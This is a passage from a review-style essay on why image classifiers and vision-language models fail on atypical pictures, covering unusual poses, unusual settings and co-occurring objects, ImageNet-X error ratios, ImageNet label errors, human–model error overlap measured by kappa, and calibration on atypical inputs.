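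Favouring both extremes narrowed the gap between typical and atypical pictures from 18 points to 12. But favouring typical pictures, atypical pictures or pictures that people would find memorable also helped with the atypical test set, so it is hard to see these results as support for prototype theory in particular. Random weights gained 1.3 points, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

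### Unusual poses

A violin seen end-on is still a good example of a violin. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used three-dimensional computer models of 51 objects from ImageNet's categories, which let them rotate an object without changing anything else. They showed each object against a plain background, upright and in unusual poses. "Unusual" here means rotated away from upright, as nobody rated how typical the poses looked.

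To choose the poses, the researchers made 180 random rotations of each object and ran them through EfficientNet, one of the best networks at this task. For each object, they kept one pose that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six of the objects, so the final set had 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones. On each trial, the viewer chose between the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses, so chance accuracy was 50%.

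Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Half a second of flickering noise followed each picture, which disrupts further processing. Afterwards the participants judged the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

| Viewer | Accuracy on upright objects (%) | Accuracy on rotated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
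| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The last three rows are vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. Two versions of Google's Gemini did about as well as people with unlimited time, for reasons the researchers could not determine, and the other five vision-language models did worse. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, but more recent networks also have trouble with unfamiliar views. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested networks including DINOv3 and SigLIP2 on marking out regions of a picture, not naming objects, and found that performance typically fell as the view moved away from the reference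 views.

Testing on poses that EfficientNet got wrong understates the accuracy of other networks, because networks share many of their errors. The five image networks were right on 80% of the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54% of those it had mislabelled. The mislabelled poses made up almost half of the rotated pictures, but in earlier work EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. Reweighting the two figures to match that rate gives the networks an estimated accuracy of about 76% on random poses instead of 67%, still far below people, who were nearly perfect on both kinds of pose. The artificial look of the pictures does not explain the gap either, since the networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only ten degrees.

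An ideal experiment would change an object's typicality and nothing else. Rotation comes close, but turning a watch, for example, can also hide its face. People were 98.9% accurate, so the rotated pictures contained enough information to choose between two labels, though perhaps not always enough to name the object without help.

At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the networks, even though they knew what a violin was. An error on an odd view can therefore come from too little processing rather than from lacking the concept. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that, with more time, the brain may gather more evidence or pass signals back and forth between visual areas, which seems to begin about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears. Eye movements and signals from other parts of the brain probably contribute only after 150 milliseconds, so they can't explain the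 improvement between the two brief exposures. In an older experiment by the psychologist Jolicoeur, the time people needed to name a drawing of an everyday object rose in proportion to its rotation from upright. The image networks, by contrast, pass every picture through their layers once, however hard it is to recognize.

Still, the networks did not behave quite like people in a hurry. The researchers compared errors with a statistic called kappa:

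κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. By this measure, the networks' errors matched one another significantly better than they matched the errors of people who had 40 milliseconds. The networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest, based on selected examples, that people in a hurry rely on overall structure and networks on details.

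Rotating photographs during training helps networks recognize objects turned within the plane of the picture, but helps much less with objects turned in depth. Those would require new photographs, and *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that collecting enough of them to make a difference alongside a training set of 300 million pictures would be impractical.

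### A cow on a beach

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, reported the labels that a commercial image-recognition service gave to three photographs of ordinary cows. It labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken by the water, it gave "mammal" but not "cow".

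For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild to record passing animals. A camera trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The researchers trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of animals was similar in the two sets of test pictures, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

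The researchers then cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background. Errors fell to 8% at the familiar locations and 20% at the new ones. The background evidently caused many of the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The cropped pictures still contain a little background and reflect each location's lighting and camera. The coyotes and bobcats at the new locations were no less typical of their species, but the training data had no pictures from those locations.

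### Measuring unusual company

*Stranger Things* takes up the same problem with newer models and measures how unusual an object's company is. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, call a model's reliance on familiar surroundings "typicality bias". They worked mainly with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every object from 80 categories. Their measure is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two kinds of object appear together with how often they would by chance:

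NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of photographs that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both objects. The result is 1 if the two objects always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 in the limit where they never appear together.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, 20 contain a toaster, 50 contain a microwave and 10 contain both. If the two objects appeared independently, we would expect one photograph to contain both (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). The actual number is ten times higher, so with base-10 logarithms NPMI is log 10 / (−log 0.01) = 1 / 2 = 0.5. Now suppose that 200 photographs contain a car and one contains both a car and a toaster. We would expect four by chance, so NPMI is log 0.25 / (−log 0.001) = −0.60 / 3 = −0.2. The denominator keeps scores comparable between common and rare objects.

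NPMI describes a pair of objects, not how good an example either object is of its category. Five people judged from the names alone how often 200 pairs occur together in real life, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI.

For each kind of object, Gairola and colleagues called the top 20% of its partners by NPMI typical and the bottom 20% atypical. They then compared a model's scores on photographs containing typical partners but no atypical ones with its scores on photographs where the reverse was true.

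| Model | Type | Typical minus atypical (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, larger version | Object detector | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector guided by text | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with an added classifier | Network trained without labels | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Object detector | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Vision-language model | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Vision-language model | 11.0 |

An object detector names each object and marks where it is. Different types of model are scored in different ways, so the sizes of their gaps are only roughly comparable. Some of each gap also comes from how the researchers divided the photographs. When they ranked the pairs by how often each occurs in another collection, the gaps for the models they rechecked shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

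Models trained on more pictures did not have smaller gaps. OpenCLIP learned from two billion pictures and had a larger gap than CLIP, which learned from 400 million. Three generations of DINO, each trained on more pictures than the last, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points on the synthetic scenes described below. The generations also differ in method, so data may not be the only reason. Larger networks trained on the same data did have smaller gaps. The gap fell from 28.1 points in the smallest version to 19.8 in the largest for DINOv3, and from 16.5 to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, though most of OpenCLIP's improvement came before the largest size.

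### Synthetic scenes

Real photographs of odd combinations are scarce, and they may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as how large or clear the objects are. The researchers therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial scenes. Each has a main object and up to five other objects, which are all typical for it, all atypical, or never seen with it in COCO's training photographs. In most cases a language model planned the layout and wrote a description, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, made a picture from the description. Other programs then located the objects and discarded scenes with missing or extra ones, leaving fewer than half of the generated scenes.

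The clearest result came from a version of DINOv3 that had been fully retrained on COCO. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed objects and false reports, fell from 91 to 89 as the number of typical companions rose from none to four. With atypical companions, it fell from 92 to 48. The extra objects alone can't explain the larger drop, because the typical scenes had just as many. The detectors' scores fell much less. Grounding DINO lost only 2.4 points on average, perhaps because a detector has to find each object's position and can't judge the picture as a whole.

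Bad rendering might also make strange scenes harder. In scenes where the main object appeared with others, the typical and atypical versions had objects of closely matched size and position. Gairola and colleagues also asked people to list everything they could see in 200 scenes from an early version of the set. People named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of those where it was with objects it never appears with in COCO, so it was plainly visible to them. On the same scenes, the retrained DINOv3 fell from 98% to 67%.

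*Stranger Things* also tested LLaVA-OneVision, a fairly small chat model that accepts images. Its gaps on the synthetic scenes were relatively small and did not grow with the number of companions, though the researchers scored it differently from the other models. They did not test the large commercial chat models. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested several vision-language models, including GPT-5, by asking whether a photograph contained a given object. On 50 questions about objects that suited the scene, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field, four models had F1 scores of 96 to 100. When the researchers used the same photographs but asked about unexpected objects that were present or expected objects that were absent, the scores fell to between 58 and 61. Guessing would score about 50. On 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the best model 79.6.

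These figures are weaker evidence about typicality than they look. The photographs stayed the same but the objects asked about changed, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or partly hidden. For its questions about present objects, the larger set deliberately chose from those that took up the least space. Li and colleagues give no human scores for comparison. But their questions do reveal an error that the other experiments mostly leave out, in which typical surroundings can lead a model to report an object that isn't there, such as a ball on a baseball field that has none.

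### Training with unlikely partners

If models learn to expect certain companions, training them on stranger combinations should reduce the errors. Several existing methods paste cut-out objects into training pictures. Gairola and colleagues changed the choice of what to paste. If a picture's largest object is a, the probability of pasting an object j beside it is proportional to

exp(3.5 × A), where A = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

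For the toaster in the example above, A is 0.25 for a microwave and 0.6 for a car, so a car is e^(3.5 × 0.35) ≈ 3.4 times as likely as a microwave to be pasted beside the toaster. The researchers used this rule later in training, along with several thousand generated scenes of unlikely combinations. They then averaged the resulting network with one trained by ordinary pasting.

These are the results for the retrained DINOv3:

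| Training method | Gap on COCO photographs | Gap on synthetic scenes | F1 on scenes with companions never seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Pasting real cut-outs | 3.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| Pasting real and generated cut-outs | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| The same, favouring unlikely partners | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from pasting in cut-outs, and the new rule added little. Overall accuracy did not fall, but the effect on real photographs was modest. The gap shrank by less than two points on COCO and from 7.9 to 7.7 on photographs from the other collection. The generated cut-outs and the test scenes came from related image generators, which may have helped on those scenes, although real cut-outs alone closed most of the gap there.

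The researchers also erased an accompanying object from some training pictures, so that the network often saw the main object alone. The gap on the synthetic scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2, and the gap on COCO grew slightly. Both experiments changed the training pictures and then measured the errors, so they are better evidence about causes than a comparison of error rates. The objects that appear with the main object during training affect which errors the network makes, and varying those objects helps more than removing them.

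### The object or the photograph

Only a strange form makes the object itself a poor example of its category. Pose and setting mostly concern how people photograph it. A chair with a missing leg looks odd from every angle and in every room, but the violin looks normal again when someone turns it round, and so does the cow when it returns to its pasture. The workers in the 2015 taxonomy study seem to have made a similar distinction, since their answers grouped unusual pose with unusual location and not with unusual shape.

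The distinction between an atypical object and an atypical photograph isn't perfectly sharp. Boats are meant to be on water, so someone listing their attributes might well mention it. But a boat on a trailer is still as good an example of a boat, even if its photograph may be a worse example of a boat photograph. Ratings of photographs can mix the two unless the raters know whether they are judging the object or the photograph. Training typicality has the same weakness when it is computed from whole pictures, because a picture of a cow by the sea can lie far from the others in feature space because of either the cow or the sea.

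This affects what we can learn about concepts from the errors. In the synthetic scenes, the main object appears without the things that usually accompany it, and the network misses it even though people can easily recognise it. This is good evidence that the network relies on a feature that category membership doesn't require. But that feature belongs to the photographs, and a network that misses a cow on a beach may still have learned correctly what cows look like. Abnormal objects would be a better test of that, because the missing feature is part of the object. The 2016 experiment can't settle this, because nobody measured how well people recognised its objects or separated the effect of a missing feature from that of a resemblance to something else.

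## ImageNet mistakes compared with prototypical images

The experiments above used pictures that researchers had collected or made because they were odd. Ordinary test pictures also vary, mostly in less striking ways. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) examined which of these variations are associated with classifier mistakes. For each of the 50,000 test pictures in ImageNet's validation set, a trained annotator recorded how it differed from three prototypical pictures of the same class.

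### Sixteen kinds of difference

The annotator saw the picture beside the three prototypes and ticked every difference that applied from a list of sixteen. Seven concerned the view of the object: its pose, a partial view, blocking by another object, blocking by a person, larger size, smaller size, and the presence of another prominent object. Four concerned the photograph: brighter, darker, a different background, or a different style, such as a sketch. The other five concerned the object itself: colour, shape, texture, pattern and subcategory. A shorn sheep, for example, differs in texture from a woolly one. A subcategory is a type or breed within the class, such as minivans among cars or penguins among birds.

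The annotator also described the differences in words. The sample form shows a cow standing in the water at a beach. The differences ticked on it include pose, background, colour and smaller size, and the short summary is "beach, far-away".

Annotators ticked an average of 2.4 differences per picture. They ticked pose for 80% of the pictures and background for 71%, since two photographs rarely match in either. To find the main difference in each picture, Idrissi and colleagues had a language model compare the annotator's description with the ticked items and kept the closest match. These are the counts for some of the differences:

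| Difference from the prototypes | Pictures with this difference | Pictures where it was the main one |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Another object blocks the view | 219 | 80 |
| A person blocks the view | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | 95 | 45 |

### Which differences go with mistakes

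For each difference, the researchers calculated a model's error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on pictures with the difference) / (1 − accuracy on all pictures)

Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. Texture is the main difference in 50 of the pictures, and the model gets 20 of those wrong, an error rate of 40%. The error ratio for texture is 0.40 / 0.20 = 2. Dividing texture's share of the mislabelled pictures (10%) by its share of all the pictures (5%) also gives 2. If the model gets 57 wrong out of 300 pictures that differ mainly in background, the ratio for background is 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95, so these pictures are slightly easier than average.

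The study's main example was a vision transformer that labelled 84% of the pictures correctly. Differences in texture, subcategory and occlusion (something blocking the view of the object) were 2.02 to 2.11 times as common among its mistakes as overall. Differences in pose, brightness and pattern were no more common among its mistakes than overall. The study covered about 2,200 models from 2022 or earlier, and models of very different designs had similar weak points. For ResNet-50, an older and widely used network, differences in texture were about 2.5 times as common among mistakes as overall.

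A picture can differ from the prototypes without being harder for the model to classify. Which differences make it harder depends partly on training. Networks usually train on pictures with random crops and colour changes. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying only the strength of these alterations. Stronger cropping made differences in pose less common among the network's mistakes but differences in subcategory more common. Stronger colour changes helped the network handle differences in colour and brightness but made it more sensitive to pose.

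The differences with high ratios are also rare. Texture, subcategory and the two kinds of blocking were the main difference in only 1,009 pictures, about 2% of the set. At twice the usual error rate, these pictures would account for about 4% of the vision transformer's roughly 8,000 mistakes. For the 80 pictures in which another object blocked the view, a doubled error rate means about 26 mistakes, too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

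The result for pose need not conflict with the experiment on rotated objects, where networks did much worse than people. A tick for pose means only that the object's pose or position differed from those in three particular photographs. A dog facing left gets the same tick as a dog lying upside down, and a cow in an unfamiliar meadow gets the same tick for background as a cow on a beach. A few very odd poses or settings could therefore cause many errors and still hardly affect the average.

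### Prototypes chosen by a network

The prototypes in *ImageNet-X* are the images in each class that ResNet-50 labelled correctly with the highest confidence, so they are typical by a model's standard. The annotators described how other images differed from the prototypes but did not rate how good an example of its class any image was.

This choice partly determines the result, because ResNet-50 is right about all the prototypes by definition. On average, 115 more accurate models labelled 99.4% of them correctly, and Idrissi and colleagues conclude that good models agree on the prototypes. The comparison therefore starts from pictures that networks find easy, so a low error rate close to the prototypes would be expected.

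Using the network's most confident pictures as prototypes could also exaggerate the contrast between kinds of difference. If a network relies heavily on texture and hardly at all on pose, the sheep in its three most confident pictures will all have ordinary wool but may face in any direction. Annotators will then tick texture only for the few sheep with unusual coats, which the network tends to get wrong, and pose for nearly every sheep, including the easy ones. Texture will have a high error ratio and pose a ratio close to 1. Those ratios would correctly describe the network's weak points, but they would not show which sheep people consider poor examples.

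Pictures that a network is confident about may not be especially good examples for people. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), online workers saw six classes, each represented by six pictures, and assigned a new picture to one of them. They were right 52.4% of the time when the network had high confidence in the six pictures and 49.8% when the six were random. The margin of error on each figure was more than three points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

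Stock and Cisse also selected prototypes by choosing pictures that a network still labelled correctly after small deliberate alterations. For the class "basketball", about 78% of these prototypes showed at least one black person, compared with 53% of the training pictures. A network's prototypes can therefore reflect an association unrelated to membership in the class.

### Wrong and disputed labels

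Many of these mistakes may not be real errors, because a model is also marked wrong when the official label is wrong, or when the picture shows several things and the model names a different one. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by scoring ImageNet's original labels as if they were a model's answers, using corrected labels from a 2020 audit as the key. The original labels did worst on the same kinds of picture as the models, and the researchers acknowledge that this might explain the models' apparent weaknesses.

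A mislabeled image can easily look like an atypical example. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class is meant for striped domestic cats, but in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found that many of its pictures show actual tigers. An annotator comparing one of these with three pictures of domestic cats could reasonably tick "subcategory" or "pattern". A network that answered "tiger" would be marked wrong, and the result would look like an error on an unusual cat.

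Several studies have reviewed models' supposed mistakes. For each one, Stock and Cisse showed five online workers the image and the model's answer, and asked whether the answer was relevant to the picture. Counting an answer as correct when at least four workers accepted it lowered the error rate of the network ResNet-101 from 22.69% to 9.47%, so 58% of its supposed mistakes were counted as correct. The question was lenient, however, since "wing" is relevant to a picture of an aeroplane. The workers also reviewed only answers that had been marked wrong, so the correction could only lower the error rate.

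In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a large vision transformer on 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier team had listed all the acceptable labels it could find. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers examined every one, discussed the cases on which they disagreed, and found that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or debatable or the official label was faulty. The title refers to a picture labelled "dough" that the model called "bagel".

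The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes by type:

| Type of mistake | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog | 64.0 |
| Confusion with a similar thing that has no ImageNet class | 14.3 |
| Answer apparently prompted by surroundings or another misleading cue | 13.8 |
| Atypical example that resembles the class the model chose | 7.9 |

The last row, "non-prototypical", covers about 30 pictures. One shows a stove that the model labeled a hamper. The panel also judged 40.7% of the 378 mistakes to be "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes, so a good many real errors remained after the review.

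The figure of 7.9% probably understates the role of atypical examples. The panel gave each mistake only one type, so an unusual-looking dog that the model mistook for a similar breed would probably count as a confusion of similar classes. In one case, the model called a hammer a shovel. The hammer was standing upright outdoors, as were the shovels in all ten of the most similar training pictures. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. Vasudevan and colleagues filed this mistake under misleading cues, though the picture is plainly an unusual photograph of a hammer. They also do not report how many of the pictures the model labelled correctly were atypical. If 2% of all pictures met their description of atypical, such pictures would be about four times as common among the mistakes as overall, but if 8% did, they would not be over-represented.

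In a newer audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues trained seven annotators to mark every object that a viewer would notice quickly and that belongs to an ImageNet class. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the pictures showed nothing from any ImageNet class. In 33.3% of the pictures, more than one label was correct. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, each of which has its own class. Annotators for *ImageNet-X* could mark a picture as having multiple objects, but they did so for only 1,837 pictures, less than 4% of the set, so their marks can't identify most of the pictures with more than one correct label.

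The auditors also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier audits and found that 57.2% of the validation pictures appeared in more than one audit, but only 33% of the whole set had identical labels in every audit that reviewed them. They estimated that 15% to 21% of pictures should have several labels, while Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an estimate of 30%. Some of this disagreement is about borderline items, but much of it comes from how ImageNet defines its classes. For example, it has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and two classes that contain sunglasses.

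Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the labels from Volkov and colleagues to check the mistakes of individual networks and groups of networks. Of the pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong official label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. This is less than the share of mistakes that the two earlier studies excused:

| Study | Model | Mistakes excused | Reason for excusing them |
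|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Cisse | ResNet-101 | 58% | At least four of five workers accepted the model's answer |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Large vision transformer | 44% | The panel found the answer correct or debatable, or the official label faulty |
| Guo | ResNet-50 | 28% | The official label was wrong |

Guo's figure is lower partly because it leaves out pictures in which the official label and the model's answer are both correct. Label problems thus account for a large part of the apparent mistakes, but many errors remain. Correcting the labels can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as when a tiger was labelled "tiger cat" and the network gave the same answer. With the new labels, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet rose by no more than 1.2 points, probably because they had learned some of the labelling mistakes.

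It is unclear how much of the *ImageNet-X* result would remain if the labels were corrected. Idrissi and colleagues did not report error ratios for correctly labelled pictures alone. Even excluding the mislabelled pictures might skew the ratios, because people may be more likely to mislabel unusual objects. The best test would correct the labels and keep all the pictures, then calculate the ratios separately for pictures that show only one object.

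### Pictures that every network gets wrong

Networks tend to fail on the same pictures. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared eleven networks with very different designs and training methods. They found that all the networks were right about 46.0% of the validation pictures, which they called "trivial", and wrong about 11.5%, which they called "impossible". (One passage in the paper allows a single exception in each group.)

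Such agreement is far greater than chance would produce. In a separate test, the researchers compared 13 networks, most of them versions of the same design, with accuracies of about 69%. All 13 classified 48.2% of the pictures correctly and 14.3% incorrectly. If every picture were equally hard and the networks made their errors independently, all 13 would classify only 0.69¹³, or 0.8%, of the pictures correctly, and there would probably be no picture among the 50,000 that all 13 got wrong.

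Many of the impossible pictures have bad labels, so they are not necessarily poor examples of their categories. Meding and colleagues thought that label errors played only a minor part, because an audit had found errors in about 6% of the pictures. Guo's results suggest a much larger part. Of the pictures that 66 networks all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11%, or 204 pictures, showed a single, correctly labelled object. Atypicality is more likely to be the real cause of the errors in these pictures than in the others.

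Difficulty also depends on the class. "Tiger cat", "notebook" and "sunglass" were among the ten classes on which the network Meding and colleagues used did worst. Kisel and colleagues list all three as overlapping with another class. An ordinary picture of a laptop can be hard to label correctly if "laptop" and "notebook" are both possible answers.

People can often tell which pictures a network will misclassify. Meding and colleagues showed nine people 149 pairs, each with one trivial and one impossible picture, and asked which would be easier for a network to classify. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. Seven of the nine knew something about research on such networks, but the other two also scored far above chance.

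These people were judging difficulty, and may have based their judgments on typicality or on clutter, small objects or a blocked view. The question did not mention a category, and typicality is relative to one. A photograph of a desk covered in office equipment looks difficult whether or not the mouse on it is a typical mouse.

A second experiment gives some idea of what people might have noticed. Eight people looked at 100 trivial pictures, 100 impossible ones and 100 in between. They said how many categories of object each picture contained, whether one category was the main one, and whether the presentation was unusual, for example in orientation, size or viewpoint. The following figures are the average accuracy of the networks, after the researchers removed pictures with known label errors and made the three groups equal in size:

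| People's judgment | Networks' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal presentation | 61 |
| Slightly odd presentation | 55 |
| Very odd presentation | 34 |
| Clear main category | 64 |
| Possibly a main category | 44 |
| No main category | 37 |

Odd presentation and the lack of a main object are therefore both associated with error. But the first question was about how the object appeared in the photograph, so it measured the typicality of the view more than that of the object. The viewers also agreed less about oddness than about whether there was a main category. Guo's figures also show that the audit had missed many label errors. After the removals, each group had 57 pictures left, so at least one group, presumably the impossible pictures, must have lost 43 of its 100 to label errors.

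### Whether people and machines miss the same pictures

If machines make more mistakes on the examples that people find poor, they should tend to miss the same pictures as rushed or careless people, who also make more mistakes on atypical items. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared people with 13 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as birds, ships and trucks. Three sets of labels from online workers were 82% to 83% accurate. The classifiers, trained on labels of this kind, were 84.5% to 90% accurate.

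The machines often made the same mistakes as each other but shared fewer of them with people. People's accuracy depended only slightly on how confident the machines were. People were less accurate than the machines overall, but more accurate on pictures where the machines had low confidence. Both people and machines did worse on pictures that people disagreed about or took longer to label. Human disagreement and labeling time therefore predicted the machines' errors better than the machines' confidence predicted people's errors.

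Careless labelling may explain some of this asymmetry. In another set of CIFAR-10 pictures, each with about 50 human votes, the most common vote differed from the official label for only 0.8% of pictures, according to Guo. Many individual mistakes are therefore probably slips, which would weaken any match with the machines' errors. Disagreement and slow answers are also imperfect signs of a poor example, because the object in such a small picture may just be hard to make out.

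Other studies measure shared errors with kappa, the statistic used in the experiment on rotated objects (0 for chance overlap, 1 for identical errors). *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on pictures unlike those in their training data and found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, which is above chance but far from identical errors.

A low kappa is hard to interpret when the viewers differ in accuracy, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a person 70%. Even if the person misses every picture that the model misses, they agree on only 75% of the pictures. They would agree on 68% by chance (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30). Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, although their errors overlap as much as possible. People also differ from one another, and *Do Machines Fail Like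 Humans?* (2026) found that the overlap in their errors depends on how distorted the pictures are. A model's kappa is therefore best compared with the kappa between people on the same pictures.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, made this comparison for 45 models, using 80 black silhouettes of things such as bears, chairs and aeroplanes. Each viewer chose one of 16 labels. The ten people were right 71.9% of the time on average, and 34 of the models did better. Only four matched the overlap between people, which was 0.489. These are some of the results:

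| Viewer | Accuracy (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 0.315 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 76.2 | 0.218 |

The vision transformer and GPT-5.5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5.5's mistakes were much more like people's. Newer models' mistakes were not always more like people's, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower kappa than Opus 4.6. The test used only 80 pictures, so small differences between models mean little. Silhouettes also remove texture, and differences in texture were among those most closely linked to error in *ImageNet-X*. Athreya and Malladi did not collect typicality ratings, so the shared mistakes may have been on oddly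 shaped bears and chairs or on outlines that could belong to several things.

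## Examples that are rare in the training data

A classifier may fail on a picture because its training data contained few similar pictures. Such a picture has low training typicality, however typical people judge it to be. A picture of a penguin can have low training typicality, and so can a picture of an ordinary robin taken from below in the rain. Researchers can compute training typicality for every item in a large collection without collecting human ratings.

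### Distance from every class

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, defined the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(X = x | Y = y)

P(X = x | Y = y) is the probability density of x among the members of class y, which is high where members of the class are common. The formula uses the class with the highest density, and the minus sign makes the result large when even that density is low. A photograph is therefore atypical if it would be unusual in every class on the list, including dogs and teapots.

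Nobody knows the true densities, so the researchers estimated them from the training data. They took each training picture's embedding from the layer just before the network's output and treated each class as a Gaussian cloud of points. Every class has its own centre, but all the clouds have the same shape, because there are too few examples to estimate a separate shape for each class. The formula then becomes

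a(x) = ½ d(x)² + constant

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest class centre, measured in standard deviations of the cloud. An alternative measure, the average distance to the five nearest training examples, gave similar results.

An item's distance from the nearest class centre is not linked to error by definition, since that centre may belong to the wrong class. In the earlier worked example, with classes centred on 0 and 4, the item at 3 belongs to class A but lies only one standard deviation from the centre of B, so it counts as fairly typical even though the classifier mislabels it. The item at −3 is much more atypical, and the classifier gets it right. The error rate rises to about a third just inside two standard deviations from the nearest centre, then drops almost to zero, because everything farther out lies on the side away from the other class.

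For language models, the researchers measured how atypical a prompt is by the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the whole prompt. In one collection of news articles, a report that Delta Air Lines might file for bankruptcy was among the most typical 1%. Each extra word lowers the prompt's probability, so long prompts tend to count as atypical whatever they are about.

### Accuracy and overconfidence

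A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should have the correct label. If fewer do, it is overconfident. To measure this, researchers commonly sort predictions into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, and makes another 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. An inaccurate classifier can still be well calibrated if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

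Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided test items into five equal groups by atypicality and calculated the ECE of each, in points:

| Network and data | Most typical | Second | Third | Fourth | Least typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 37.1 |
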